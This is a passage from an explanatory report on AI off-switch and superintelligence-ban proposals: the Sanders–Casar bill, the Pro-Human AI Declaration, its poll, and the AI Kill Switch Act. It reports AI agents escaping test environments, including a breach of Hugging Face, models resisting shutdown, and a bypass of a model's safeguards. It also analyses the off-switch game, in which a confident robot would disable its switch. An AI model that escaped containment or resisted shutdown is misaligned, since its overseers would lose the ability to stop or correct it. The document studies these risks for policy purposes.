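2. A sufficiently capable system could prevent its operators from using the switch, or do irreversible harm before they use it.
3. Developers cannot reliably tell in advance whether a new system would do either.
4. The possible harm is so great that avoiding it is worth the cost of waiting.

If all four are true, governments should prohibit such systems until somebody shows that they are safe.

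A kill switch can sometimes prevent the creation of a dangerous system, because a developer can test saved versions of a model during training and halt the run if one looks dangerous. But the developer must know what to test for, and some abilities become apparent only when people connect a finished model to tools.

Harm could occur before a model is shut down. If the model has already told someone how to make a dangerous virus, switching it off does not take the information back. Operators may also be slow to notice a problem, and even a switch that works within a second is useless until they do. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 agents gained access to the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. The company took nearly two weeks to discover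 it.

There is less evidence that a system could defeat operators who are trying to stop it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil-society article on the OECD's AI website, mentions models that have resisted shutdown or modification, but no developer has publicly reported a model it could not stop. This part of the argument is a forecast about more capable systems. It is plausible because an agent that can break into other companies' computers might also be able to copy itself onto them.

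The same article gives good reasons to accept that developers cannot tell in advance. It considers whether they could prove that a large language model will never cross a red line, and concludes that "probably they cannot", because they do not understand the model's internal workings well enough. The model also learns by imitating human text, which contains much behaviour that nobody wants in a machine. People also search for prompts that defeat its safeguards, so a low error rate on ordinary questions is weak evidence that the safeguards will hold.

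Even without such attackers, rare failures are hard to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every ten million requests. A test of 10,000 random requests would miss the problem 99.9% of the time, but a service handling a billion requests a day would have about 100 failures daily. This reasoning also applies to today's models, which is a problem for campaigners. The article accepts this implication and says that developers who cannot make a rigorous case for safety will have to find new designs.

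Whether delaying superintelligence is worthwhile depends on what people do with the time. If building it now carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, and ten more years of research would reduce the risk to 4%, many people would accept a ten-year delay in new medicines. They would be less willing if the research reduced the risk only to 9.9%. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the statement does not specify who should do the research or pay for it.

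A prohibition and an off-switch can also work together. The article compares red lines to the rules for nuclear power, which require an operator to show that a serious accident is extremely unlikely before starting a reactor. Reactors still have emergency shutdown systems.

### Objections to a ban

Critics can fairly object that the terms are vague. The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release says "most cognitive tasks". A system that surpassed everyone at mathematics, programming and law but could not manage a long project might meet the press release's definition but not the introduction's. Developers need to know which definition applies before they start training a system.

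The article on the OECD's website suggests that policymakers start with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Self-replication is relatively easy to define because copying is an identifiable act, but "power-seeking" is much harder because a system may acquire more computing power simply to finish a user's task. This method is sensible but slow, and the red lines campaign allowed only 15 months for an agreement.

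The statement also does not say who would measure "broad scientific consensus", or how broad it must be. The Asilomar organisers required 90% support. Under the same rule, slightly more than a tenth of the experts could keep the ban in place indefinitely. Under a simple majority rule, the ban could end while almost half of them still expected a disaster. The UN's new scientific panel on AI might be able to judge expert opinion, but the statement gives it no such role. "Public buy-in" raises a similar difficulty, because an American poll cannot show whether Indians or Nigerians accept a risk they would share.

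Supporters can reasonably reply that legislators would supply the details missing from a one-sentence appeal, but those details would determine whether the ban lasted five years or permanently.

A more practical worry is that a ban would favour any country that ignored it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Trump telling the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". One answer is that no country wins by building a system that nobody can control, but a government that trusts its engineers to keep control might go ahead anyway.

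The other answer is a treaty that binds everyone, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Inspectors would have some chance of finding violations, because large training runs require thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Violations would be harder to find if developers learned to train equally capable models on fewer chips.

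The red lines campaign cites earlier treaties as evidence that such agreements are possible. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging example because its inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks. The campaign also cites the landmine treaty, which succeeded without the largest military powers. That comparison is weaker because a landmine ban saves lives in the countries that join even if others don't, whereas one uncontrolled superintelligence could harm everyone.

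Finally, a ban could delay benefits. Several signatories answer that specialised tools can cure diseases without superintelligence. The statement does not restrict existing AI, so a ban would delay only the benefits that require superintelligence. Those might be very large, and people who are ill now would bear much of the loss. The signatories' answer also depends on the law being able to separate useful tools from prohibited systems, which is difficult when the same general-purpose model can help with both medicine and weapons.

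### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in Congress on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

The bill goes further than the statement because its ban is permanent, with no conditions for lifting it. Its definition of superintelligence is also broader. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, a test some models already on sale might meet. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill text covers systems that beat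 human performance in most domains or tasks, which is somewhat narrower.

A system would also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Regulators cannot wait until a system has shown it can do this, so the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Current chatbots can deceive people, so a regulator would need to decide how much deception would trigger the ban.

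The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI has a clearer boundary. It applies to systems whose training took at least 10^25 calculations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. A developer can work this out before starting, and the EU's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that may pose systemic risks. But the threshold doesn't measure how dangerous a system is. OpenAI probably exceeded it when it trained GPT-4, while a more efficient developer might build a far more capable system without reaching it.

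The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president or Congress could prolong it by leaving posts empty or withholding funding. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

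The bill keeps shutdown as a backup to the ban. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. If the campaigners are right that such systems could not be controlled, destroying one might be impossible, which is why the sponsors put the ban first.

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The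 bill would make such an agreement a goal of US foreign policy but would not delay the pause until one was reached. By early December the bill had not become law.

### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

Many civil-society groups have other priorities. The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Governments, companies, academics and civil society took part in the two-day meeting, which Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) had described in advance.

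Five coalitions, including the Global South Alliance and the Global Digital Justice Forum, published their joint assessment in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They argued that developing countries bear most of the damage from mining, energy use and exploitative labour, while the profits go elsewhere. About 2.2 billion people are offline and therefore largely missing from AI training data. The coalitions asked for compulsory assessments of environmental and human-rights risks, support for countries to build and govern their own data, and legal remedies for people harmed by AI decisions.

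The coalitions also complained that the Dialogue had too little representation of women and Indigenous Peoples and gave civil society few chances to talk directly with governments. They asked the organisers to help participants from the Global South get visas.

The coalitions want red lines based on human-rights law. Their examples include biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring, manipulative design and AI that enables lethal force. Extreme risks appear mainly in one item, on systems that worsen chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The report calls for meaningful human oversight and a precautionary approach, but does not mention superintelligence, self-replication or an off-switch. This is understandable, because someone who has lost welfare payments to a faulty program needs a way to appeal, which a ban on future systems would not provide.

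Supporters of red lines and supporters of a superintelligence ban both worry about concentrated power. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international red lines in a September speech to the Human Rights Council, in which he warned that a few men control AI with hardly any limits on their power (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). A superintelligence ban would stop those men from gaining one kind of power, but they would keep their existing models, data centres and customers, and countries without frontier developers would still depend on them.

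The differences are only partly between North and South, or between rights groups and safety groups. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records support for halting frontier AI altogether. Participants at the November summit in Barbados asked for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also asked governments, businesses and philanthropists to fund regional pools of AI chips so that poorer countries could build their own systems.

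## The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026

Rights groups and safety groups had mostly written separate texts until January 2026, when the Future of Life Institute invited both to New Orleans. Trade unionists, pastors and allies of President Trump also came. The institute released the resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March. Its principles cover topics from monopolies to children's chatbots, and call for an off-switch and a ban on systems that resist being shut down.

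### The New Orleans meeting

The coalition wrote the text at several in-person workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to the institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). The institute dates the meeting to 26–28 January. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026), a press report that this conservative signatory reposted, puts it in early January, probably by mistake. About 90 people met in a Marriott hotel, and nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room.

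The meeting page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* names participants from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and labour groups allied with actors and teachers. Other participants included the technology editor of Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*; the director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier AI; and Marc Rotenberg, who launched the Universal Guidelines in 2018.

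Richardson, who directs communications for the G20 Interfaith Forum, took part in the meeting and describes it in *Keep the Future Human*. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, opened by warning of a "race to replace" people at work and even in their close relationships. He wanted a declaration by the end of the meeting. The participants then discussed whether AI would concentrate wealth and power, what it would do to human dignity, and how it would affect freedom and privacy. Three of the declaration's five themes closely match these questions.

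The institute had considerable influence over the text. It hosted the meeting, at least a dozen of its staff attended, and it wrote the preamble. Much of the wording probably came from the earlier workshops, since ninety people could hardly have written 33 principles from scratch in three days. However, only the institute signed the preamble, so the other signatories did not have to endorse its attack on an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity.

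Press reports differ on the number of principles. The published text has 33, the number given in the press release, but Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives 34. The extra one may come from the meeting page, which lists a principle on honesty about a system's capabilities twice.

### A launch during the Pentagon dispute

The declaration appeared while the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over military AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* reports that Anthropic refused to allow its model in autonomous "kill chains", in which software chooses a target, plans an attack and uses lethal force. The company did not think the model was reliable enough. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and eventually reached an agreement with OpenAI that allowed this use. The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, according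 to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*.

The principles are less useful in this dispute than their titles suggest. One lets humans choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and a general who hands target selection to software has made such a choice. Another bars AI from controlling weapons of mass destruction, but none mentions other autonomous weapons. The principle on meaningful human control is more useful to the Pentagon's critics because it requires that people be able to override a system, and a person who cannot follow a strike quickly enough to stop it is unable to do so.

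### Who signed, and what they signed

The best-known signatories come from opposite ends of American politics. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, as did Susan Rice and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. Other signatories include AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Organisations that signed include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

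More than 40 organisations had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* when the Center for AI Safety covered its launch. By December 2026 the declaration's website showed 313 organisations, four prominent people by name and 904 others. These totals need some care because the spring list, which accompanies Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), includes a travel agent, a sports photography site and many one-person consultancies alongside the national unions. Several organisations appear twice on that list, and one Brazilian professor appears four times. At least 20 individuals gave the institute as their affiliation.

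Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, signed after the launch. His signature is surprising because he leads a team that is trying to build superintelligence, which one of the declaration's principles would prohibit for now. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, reported that he wanted the technology to serve humanity. A month later he promised to stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). His promise lets Microsoft decide when to stop, whereas the principle requires scientific consensus and public support before anyone proceeds.

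He can sign consistently only because the version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* dated to the New Orleans meeting has signatories "agree with the spirit of the following principles". Someone who accepts the spirit of a ban can still reject its terms. This qualification probably made the coalition possible, but it also makes a signature weak evidence of support for any one clause. The Alliance for Secure AI, for instance, signed the declaration but wanted something milder than Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence.

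### The five themes

| Theme | Number of principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | An off-switch; outside review of highly autonomous systems |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No monopolies; no government bailouts for AI corporations |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Tests of chatbots for harm to mental health; labels on AI-generated content |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; a right to delete personal data from training sets |
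| Responsibility and accountability for companies | 7 | Liability for defects; criminal penalties for some executives |

The declaration reuses several sentences from the institute's earlier texts. Its line on delegating decisions comes from the Asilomar principles of 2017, but omits the original ending about objectives that humans have chosen. Its principle on sharing prosperity also follows Asilomar closely. The declaration forbids systems designed to improve or replicate themselves, whereas the Asilomar principles called for strict controls on them.

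The sentence on superintelligence repeats the October 2025 statement with one small change. The earlier statement required scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", while the declaration requires consensus that it "can be". Experts might agree that a careful laboratory could build superintelligence safely but expect the actual developers to be less careful. The ban might then end under the new wording, whereas it would stay in force under the old. Nothing suggests that the drafters intended a concession, and the requirement for strong public support remains.

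### The seven principles on human control

The first principle of the Pro-Human AI Declaration is that "Humanity must remain in control", but AI systems are run by particular groups, such as company boards, armies and hospitals. Five executives who controlled the world's most powerful model would satisfy the principle if it means control by any humans, but not if it means control by humanity as a whole. The declaration addresses this problem mainly under its second theme, where major changes to work and society require "democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree".

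The second principle, meaningful human control, says that people need both the authority and the capacity to "understand, guide, proscribe, and override" AI systems. Capacity is harder to establish than authority, which a rule can grant quickly. Large models remain opaque even to their developers, so under a strict reading no frontier model would comply.

The third principle is the conditional ban on superintelligence. The fourth calls for the off-switch, and the fifth, "No Reckless Architectures", bans designs that could defeat one. The sixth calls for independent oversight of highly autonomous systems whose controllability is "not obvious". This oversight would begin unusually early, before development. The overseers would have "genuine authority" to prohibit a system, unlike the auditors in the White House accord.

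The word "obvious" is a weakness in the sixth principle, because developers tend to be more confident in their own systems than outsiders are. If a developer decides whether its own system is obviously controllable, it can exempt the system from review, much as companies in the European Union can decide that a listed system poses no significant risk. A law would need to give that decision to somebody else or replace "obvious" with a test.

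The seventh principle requires companies to describe their systems' capabilities and limitations honestly, but not to explain how a model reaches its answers, so a company could comply today. The principle also supports the other six. A hospital cannot plan for a shutdown if the supplier has exaggerated how well its model notices its own errors, and a regulator cannot decide which systems count as powerful if developers understate what theirs can do.

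### Five questions for the off-switch clause

The off-switch clause names "human operators" but leaves the other questions open, and neighbouring principles fill only part of the gap.

Even the word "operators" is ambiguous. The Pentagon dispute involved an Anthropic model that the military used in Project Maven, a targeting system. If the operators are the officers who run Maven, Anthropic needs no switch of its own. If Anthropic is also an operator, a private supplier could halt a military system during an operation, which few governments would accept.

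The clause does not specify who may order a shutdown, but the sixth principle gives independent overseers the authority to "override", which presumably includes ordering one. Their authority covers only highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable. A powerful model that answers questions under close supervision would need an off-switch, but no outsider would have the right to order it shut down.

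The Declaration requires a kill switch but does not specify what event should trigger it. The Universal Guidelines of 2018 specified a trigger but did not require anyone to build a switch. The two clauses would work better together, and it is a pity that the Declaration did not combine them, especially since Rotenberg took part in the drafting.

The declaration is least clear about how much must stop when a model has open weights. Anyone who downloads such a model operates their own copy and can stop it, so the model complies on a literal reading. This loophole may be an oversight, or it may be intended to leave room for supporters of open software. OpenMined, which develops such software, signed the declaration.

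The declaration does not require anyone to check that the kill switch works. A separate principle calls for independent safety standards and "rigorous oversight" of AI development. A standards body could use that principle to require regular drills, or it could decide that paperwork is enough.

### Why the signatories also ban systems that resist shutdown

An off-switch is of little use if the system has a reason to disable it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley analysed this problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Hadfield-Menell and Russell later signed the declaration.

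In the game, a robot is considering an action. Its goal is to benefit its human, but it is uncertain whether this action will. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average value |
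|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0, because the human stops it | 6 |

Deferring is best because the human blocks the bad action and allows the good one. More generally, a well-informed human replaces every negative result with zero and leaves the positive results unchanged, so deferring is never worse on average than the robot's other two choices. The robot leaves its off-switch alone because doing so serves its own goal.

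The result depends on the robot's uncertainty. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, it expects 10 whether it acts or defers to the human, so it gains nothing by deferring. Even a slight disadvantage to waiting would then make it prefer to act. This is dangerous because a robot that has learned the wrong goal can be just as certain as one that has learned the right goal.

Human mistakes also lower the value of deferring. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 20, or 6 − 14*e*. With a 20% error rate, the value falls from 6 to 3.2. Above an error rate of about 43%, the robot does better to switch itself off, which is harmless.

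The outcome is worse when the robot starts out fairly confident. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting at once is worth 7 on average. Deferring to a perfect human is worth 9, but deferring to one who errs 20% of the time is worth only 6.8. The robot would then prefer to act without asking, and to disable the switch if it could. That choice would be correct by its own calculation, which is a problem for any plan to make machines safe only by giving them good intentions.

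Real language models are less safe than this robot because developers do not program them with a goal or a measured doubt about that goal. Developers reward successful work, and a model may learn from this that being stopped prevents success. The signatories therefore had good reason to require both an off switch and a system that does not resist being turned off.

The declaration says AI systems must not be "designed so that they can" self-replicate, autonomously improve themselves or resist shutdown, but this wording is harder to apply than the reasoning behind it. An agent that can copy files and rent servers has most of what it needs to copy itself, even if its developer never designed it for that. A ban on the ability would cover many agents already on sale, but almost no developers would be affected if the ban covered only the intention. It is also unclear what counts as autonomous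 self-improvement. According to Richardson, Aguirre told the New Orleans meeting that Anthropic's Claude could already write and improve its own code, but Anthropic could reply that the improvement is not autonomous because its engineers direct the work.

### Liability, failures and influence

Three principles on liability would help enforce the demands for control. Developers and deployers would be liable for "defects, misrepresentation of capabilities, and inadequate safety controls". A missing or broken off-switch would probably count as an inadequate safety control, so a person harmed by a runaway agent could sue even if no regulator had inspected the agent. Time limits for lawsuits would have to allow for harms that emerge slowly, such as a child's dependence on a chatbot.

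The declaration would also bar companies from using AI as a "liability shield". If a bank's AI agent moved a customer's savings to a fraudster, the bank could not avoid liability by arguing that the software had made the decision. The customer might have claims against both the bank and the developer, and the declaration does not divide the loss between them. A court could consider who had caused the failure, such as whether the developer had concealed a known weakness or the bank had removed a spending limit that the developer had recommended.

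Executives would face criminal penalties if they were responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm. The principle does not specify whether an executive must have known about the danger. This matters in criminal law because an executive who ignored written warnings deserves punishment far more than one whose engineers honestly missed an unprecedented failure.

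The failure transparency principle extends the Asilomar sentence by requiring that people be able to find out "who is responsible" for a harm as well as why it happened. This addition connects the explanation to the liability clauses, because a victim cannot sue an unknown company. But the principle does not specify who is entitled to the explanation. A developer could investigate privately and give its findings only to a court, so other companies running similar systems would learn nothing from the failure.

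Finally, the Pro-Human AI Declaration says AI companies "must not be allowed undue influence over rules that govern them". American companies have a constitutional right to lobby, and legislators need their technical knowledge, so the principle's meaning depends on what counts as "undue". It might support a ban on officials moving straight into jobs at the companies they regulated, or public records of meetings with lobbyists. It could also apply to laws that company leaders propose, such as Dario Amodei's.

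### The poll

The institute published a survey with the declaration. On 19 and 20 February 2026, 1,004 likely American voters answered it online. For some questions they chose between two opposing statements, and for others they said whether they agreed with a single principle.

The broadest choice was between two visions of AI. In Statement A, AI serves people rather than replacing them, humans stay in charge, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong and companies answer for harm. In Statement B, progress moves fast, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Statement A won 80% to 10%, with 10% choosing neither. The Future of Life Institute reports that 89% of Kamala Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters preferred Statement A.

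Most respondents (77%) wanted AI to stay under human control, with people able to stop systems when needed, while 11% preferred to give it more independence for the sake of speed and scale. The ability to override AI systems had 85% support, an off-switch 83%, and the ban on behaviours such as self-replication and resistance to shutdown 76%. Support was lower for the conditional ban on superintelligence, with 69% in favour and 9% opposed.

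The press release and the website give different headline figures mostly because they draw on different kinds of question. The website's 80% comes from the choice between the two visions. In the press release, Hardin cites 83% for the "most popular principle", that humanity must remain in control, and 77% for the next, which protects children from exploitation. That ranking doesn't fit the full results, where overriding AI has 85% support and requiring AI to identify itself as artificial has 78%.

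The margin of error, ±4.7 percentage points, is too small to account for such large majorities. A simple random sample of 1,004 people would have a margin of about ±3.1, and a margin of ±4.7 corresponds to a random sample of only about 435. The loss of precision presumably comes from the weighting, which adjusted for age, race, education, past votes and performance on attention checks, including a question about politicians who did not exist.

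Question wording is a more serious concern. Statement A combines at least five popular ideas, and someone who cares only about protecting children would choose it. Statement B omits new medicines and cheaper services, the benefits that supporters of rapid development usually promise. Survey respondents also tend to agree with a statement when nobody presents the case against it. An off-switch sounds as if it has no drawbacks, and support might well have been lower if the question had mentioned a hospital losing its diagnostic software for a week.

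The institute had an obvious interest in a favourable result and published the survey to promote its own text. It deserves some credit for openly describing its method and both statements, which lets readers judge the wording. The poll is convincing evidence that American voters of both parties like the idea of human control, but it doesn't measure what they would give up for it.

### Disagreement inside the coalition

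The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* but also published a separate statement on the declaration's website, which suggests it was not fully content with the common text. Unions had reason to want more from the declaration, because its principles include broadly shared prosperity but not collective bargaining or protection for particular jobs.

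Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for people to control their own data, also attached a note to its signature. It strongly supported the general vision but wrote that provisions on liability and on competition among AI companies "will need elaboration". Those provisions would cost companies money or change the industry's structure.

The ACLU, the Heritage Foundation and the privacy group EPIC sent people to the meeting at the Marriott in New Orleans but did not sign, at least at first. Without them, the spring list of organisations looks slightly narrower than the coalition that met. Their absence does not prove that they disagreed, since large organisations often take months to approve a public position.

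The alliance also creates political problems for some of its members. Humans First, a signatory, describes itself as nonpartisan, but Spitfire News found that supporters of Trump's MAGA movement appeared throughout its official social media. Progressives may worry that they are making such a group look respectable, and conservatives may have the same worry about Progressive Democrats of America. Signatories commit to nothing beyond the text, which limits the problem, and neither side could pass a durable federal law alone.

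### Criticism from outside

According to Dawn, major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House had already dismissed the institute's work as "AI doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China win the AI race. The objection about China has some force against the ban on superintelligence, because the declaration contains no principle on international agreements and does not say whether the United States should stop alone. But it is much weaker against most of the text, because competition with China does not justify, for example, letting an American chatbot pretend to be a doctor.

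A free-market critic could add that the principles conflict. The signatories oppose monopolies, yet Google can afford wide liability and compulsory testing more easily than a company with ten employees can. The declaration limits one burden by confining pre-development review to highly autonomous systems, but it sets no size threshold for liability or for testing chatbots. A legislator could exempt small companies from some of the paperwork, but exempting them from responsibility for harm would be harder to justify, since a small company's chatbot can injure a child as badly as a large one's.

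People who work on AI ethics could also object that none of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, although most earlier texts, including the Universal Guidelines, dealt with fairness. The new text doesn't mention the environment either. A woman whom a hiring program rejects because of a career gap could cite the principles on liability and failure transparency, but no principle requires the program to treat her equally.

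The omission may have been necessary to include conservatives, many of whom distrust the way progressives use the word "fairness". Colin McGlynn, a participant from the progressive group Demand Progress, gave a broader defence in his biography on the meeting page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. He wrote that his group believes everyone who worries about AI is on the same side, and that tension between the ethics and safety camps is "counterproductive for both sides". That is a reasonable basis for a coalition, but it requires more patience from people whom biased systems already harm than from people who fear future superintelligence.

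The principle against AI personhood has a philosophical weakness. Under it, governments must never grant AI systems legal personhood, and developers should not design systems "such that they deserve" it. The second requirement implies that a machine might one day deserve personhood. If a developer built one anyway, the first requirement would still deny it that status. The ban has a practical purpose, since a company might try to make its AI system the legal person who pays for any damage, but the liability principles address that danger more directly.

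### Money behind the movement

The Future of Life Institute is rich by the standards of campaign groups, and can pay for meetings, polls and publicity that most of the other signatories could not afford. Most of its wealth came from a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Shortly before the declaration appeared, the institute began an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, budgeted at up to $8 million.

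The list of signatories doesn't show which groups receive the institute's money, so one wealthy organisation may have assembled a movement that looks broader than it is. Support from the teachers' union, SAG-AFTRA and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals is better evidence of breadth than the hundreds of small organisations that signed later, because all three answer to their own members and had little need to please a technology think tank.

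In 2025 AI industry investors and executives put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political network that opposes AI regulation, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. That is over twelve times the advertising budget of Protect What's Human. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, one of the main backers of Leading the Future, later proposed limits on AI.

### Petitions, a new coalition and an assembly

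Ekō turned the declaration into a public petition, the *Pro Human Declaration*, with a target of one million names, which it plans to deliver to policymakers and company executives around the world. People who sign it support the titles of the five themes, not the 33 principles. The petition's text is much angrier than the declaration, and blames "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" for treating the whole world as a laboratory. A million signatures would show wide discontent with AI companies, but would add little to the case for any particular principle.

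The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a more permanent organisation. It has more than 50 members on four continents, including the Atlantic Council and an AI governance group at Oxford. Its co-founders include Aguirre and Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty, and its steering committee includes the Future of Life Institute and the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network. Members plan to coordinate their policy work, test campaign messages and cooperate with countries other than the United States and China. They also want to design their own AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". This could test whether the principles are practical, because the members would have to decide what a prompt shutdown means for a real product.

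The clearest early government response focused on children and mental health. In March, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on the harms of chatbots and companion apps. The institute's *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?* called the arrangement the first formal partnership between a governor's office and a leading AI safety organisation. The plans included training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm, neither of which requires an off-switch. Florida's proposed AI Bill of Rights, which would restrict children's use of companion chatbots, passed the state senate, but the speaker of the house refused to hold a vote.

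On 15 September 2026 the institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington for more than 650 people. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, had announced that Sanders and Bannon would appear with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*, reported that Sanders and Bannon both called for stronger oversight and that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. Casar demanded an end to the AI arms race at the assembly (Common Dreams, *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*, 2026). Eight days later, he and Sanders introduced their bill to ban superintelligence.

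After the November midterm elections, the Future of Life Institute announced that "the pro-human movement is winning". The movement had gained prominent allies in both parties, but by early December Congress had not enacted the declaration's off-switch clause.

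## The AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress

The Pro-Human signatories asked for an off-switch in one sentence. On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the fifteen-page *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep an off-switch and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

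### Two events in the summer of 2026

A press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), cites two recent events as reasons for the bill. In one, which OpenAI disclosed in July, models the company was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the other, a government order took two Anthropic models offline.

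At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

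The department was probably relying on export controls. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Officials can impose a control by letter, without public consultation, and had done so before to block sales of advanced chips to China. They had never used export law to control access to an AI model.

The law probably does not reach that far. A customer who types questions to a model on Anthropic's servers never receives the weights. In January the House had passed a separate bill to bring foreign remote access under export control, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they help somebody build a cyber weapon. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog replies that the letter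 named the two models and did not refer to individual answers.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, defending the government, said that the flaw could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the researchers had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models shared.

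The department lifted the controls before the end of June, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on relations with Europe, argued that the order was meant to stop attackers but had hurt the people who defend networks and angered Europeans.

Rozenshtein concluded that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to set standards and a procedure. Lieu (2026) reached the same conclusion in *AI is already too powerful*, complaining that officials had no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

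### The groups that endorsed the bill

Five advocacy groups support the bill in the press release, for different reasons. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that the law does not guarantee that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that companies should never deploy advanced models without a reliable off-switch. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that developers who can stop their agents will release products faster and win customers from those who can't.

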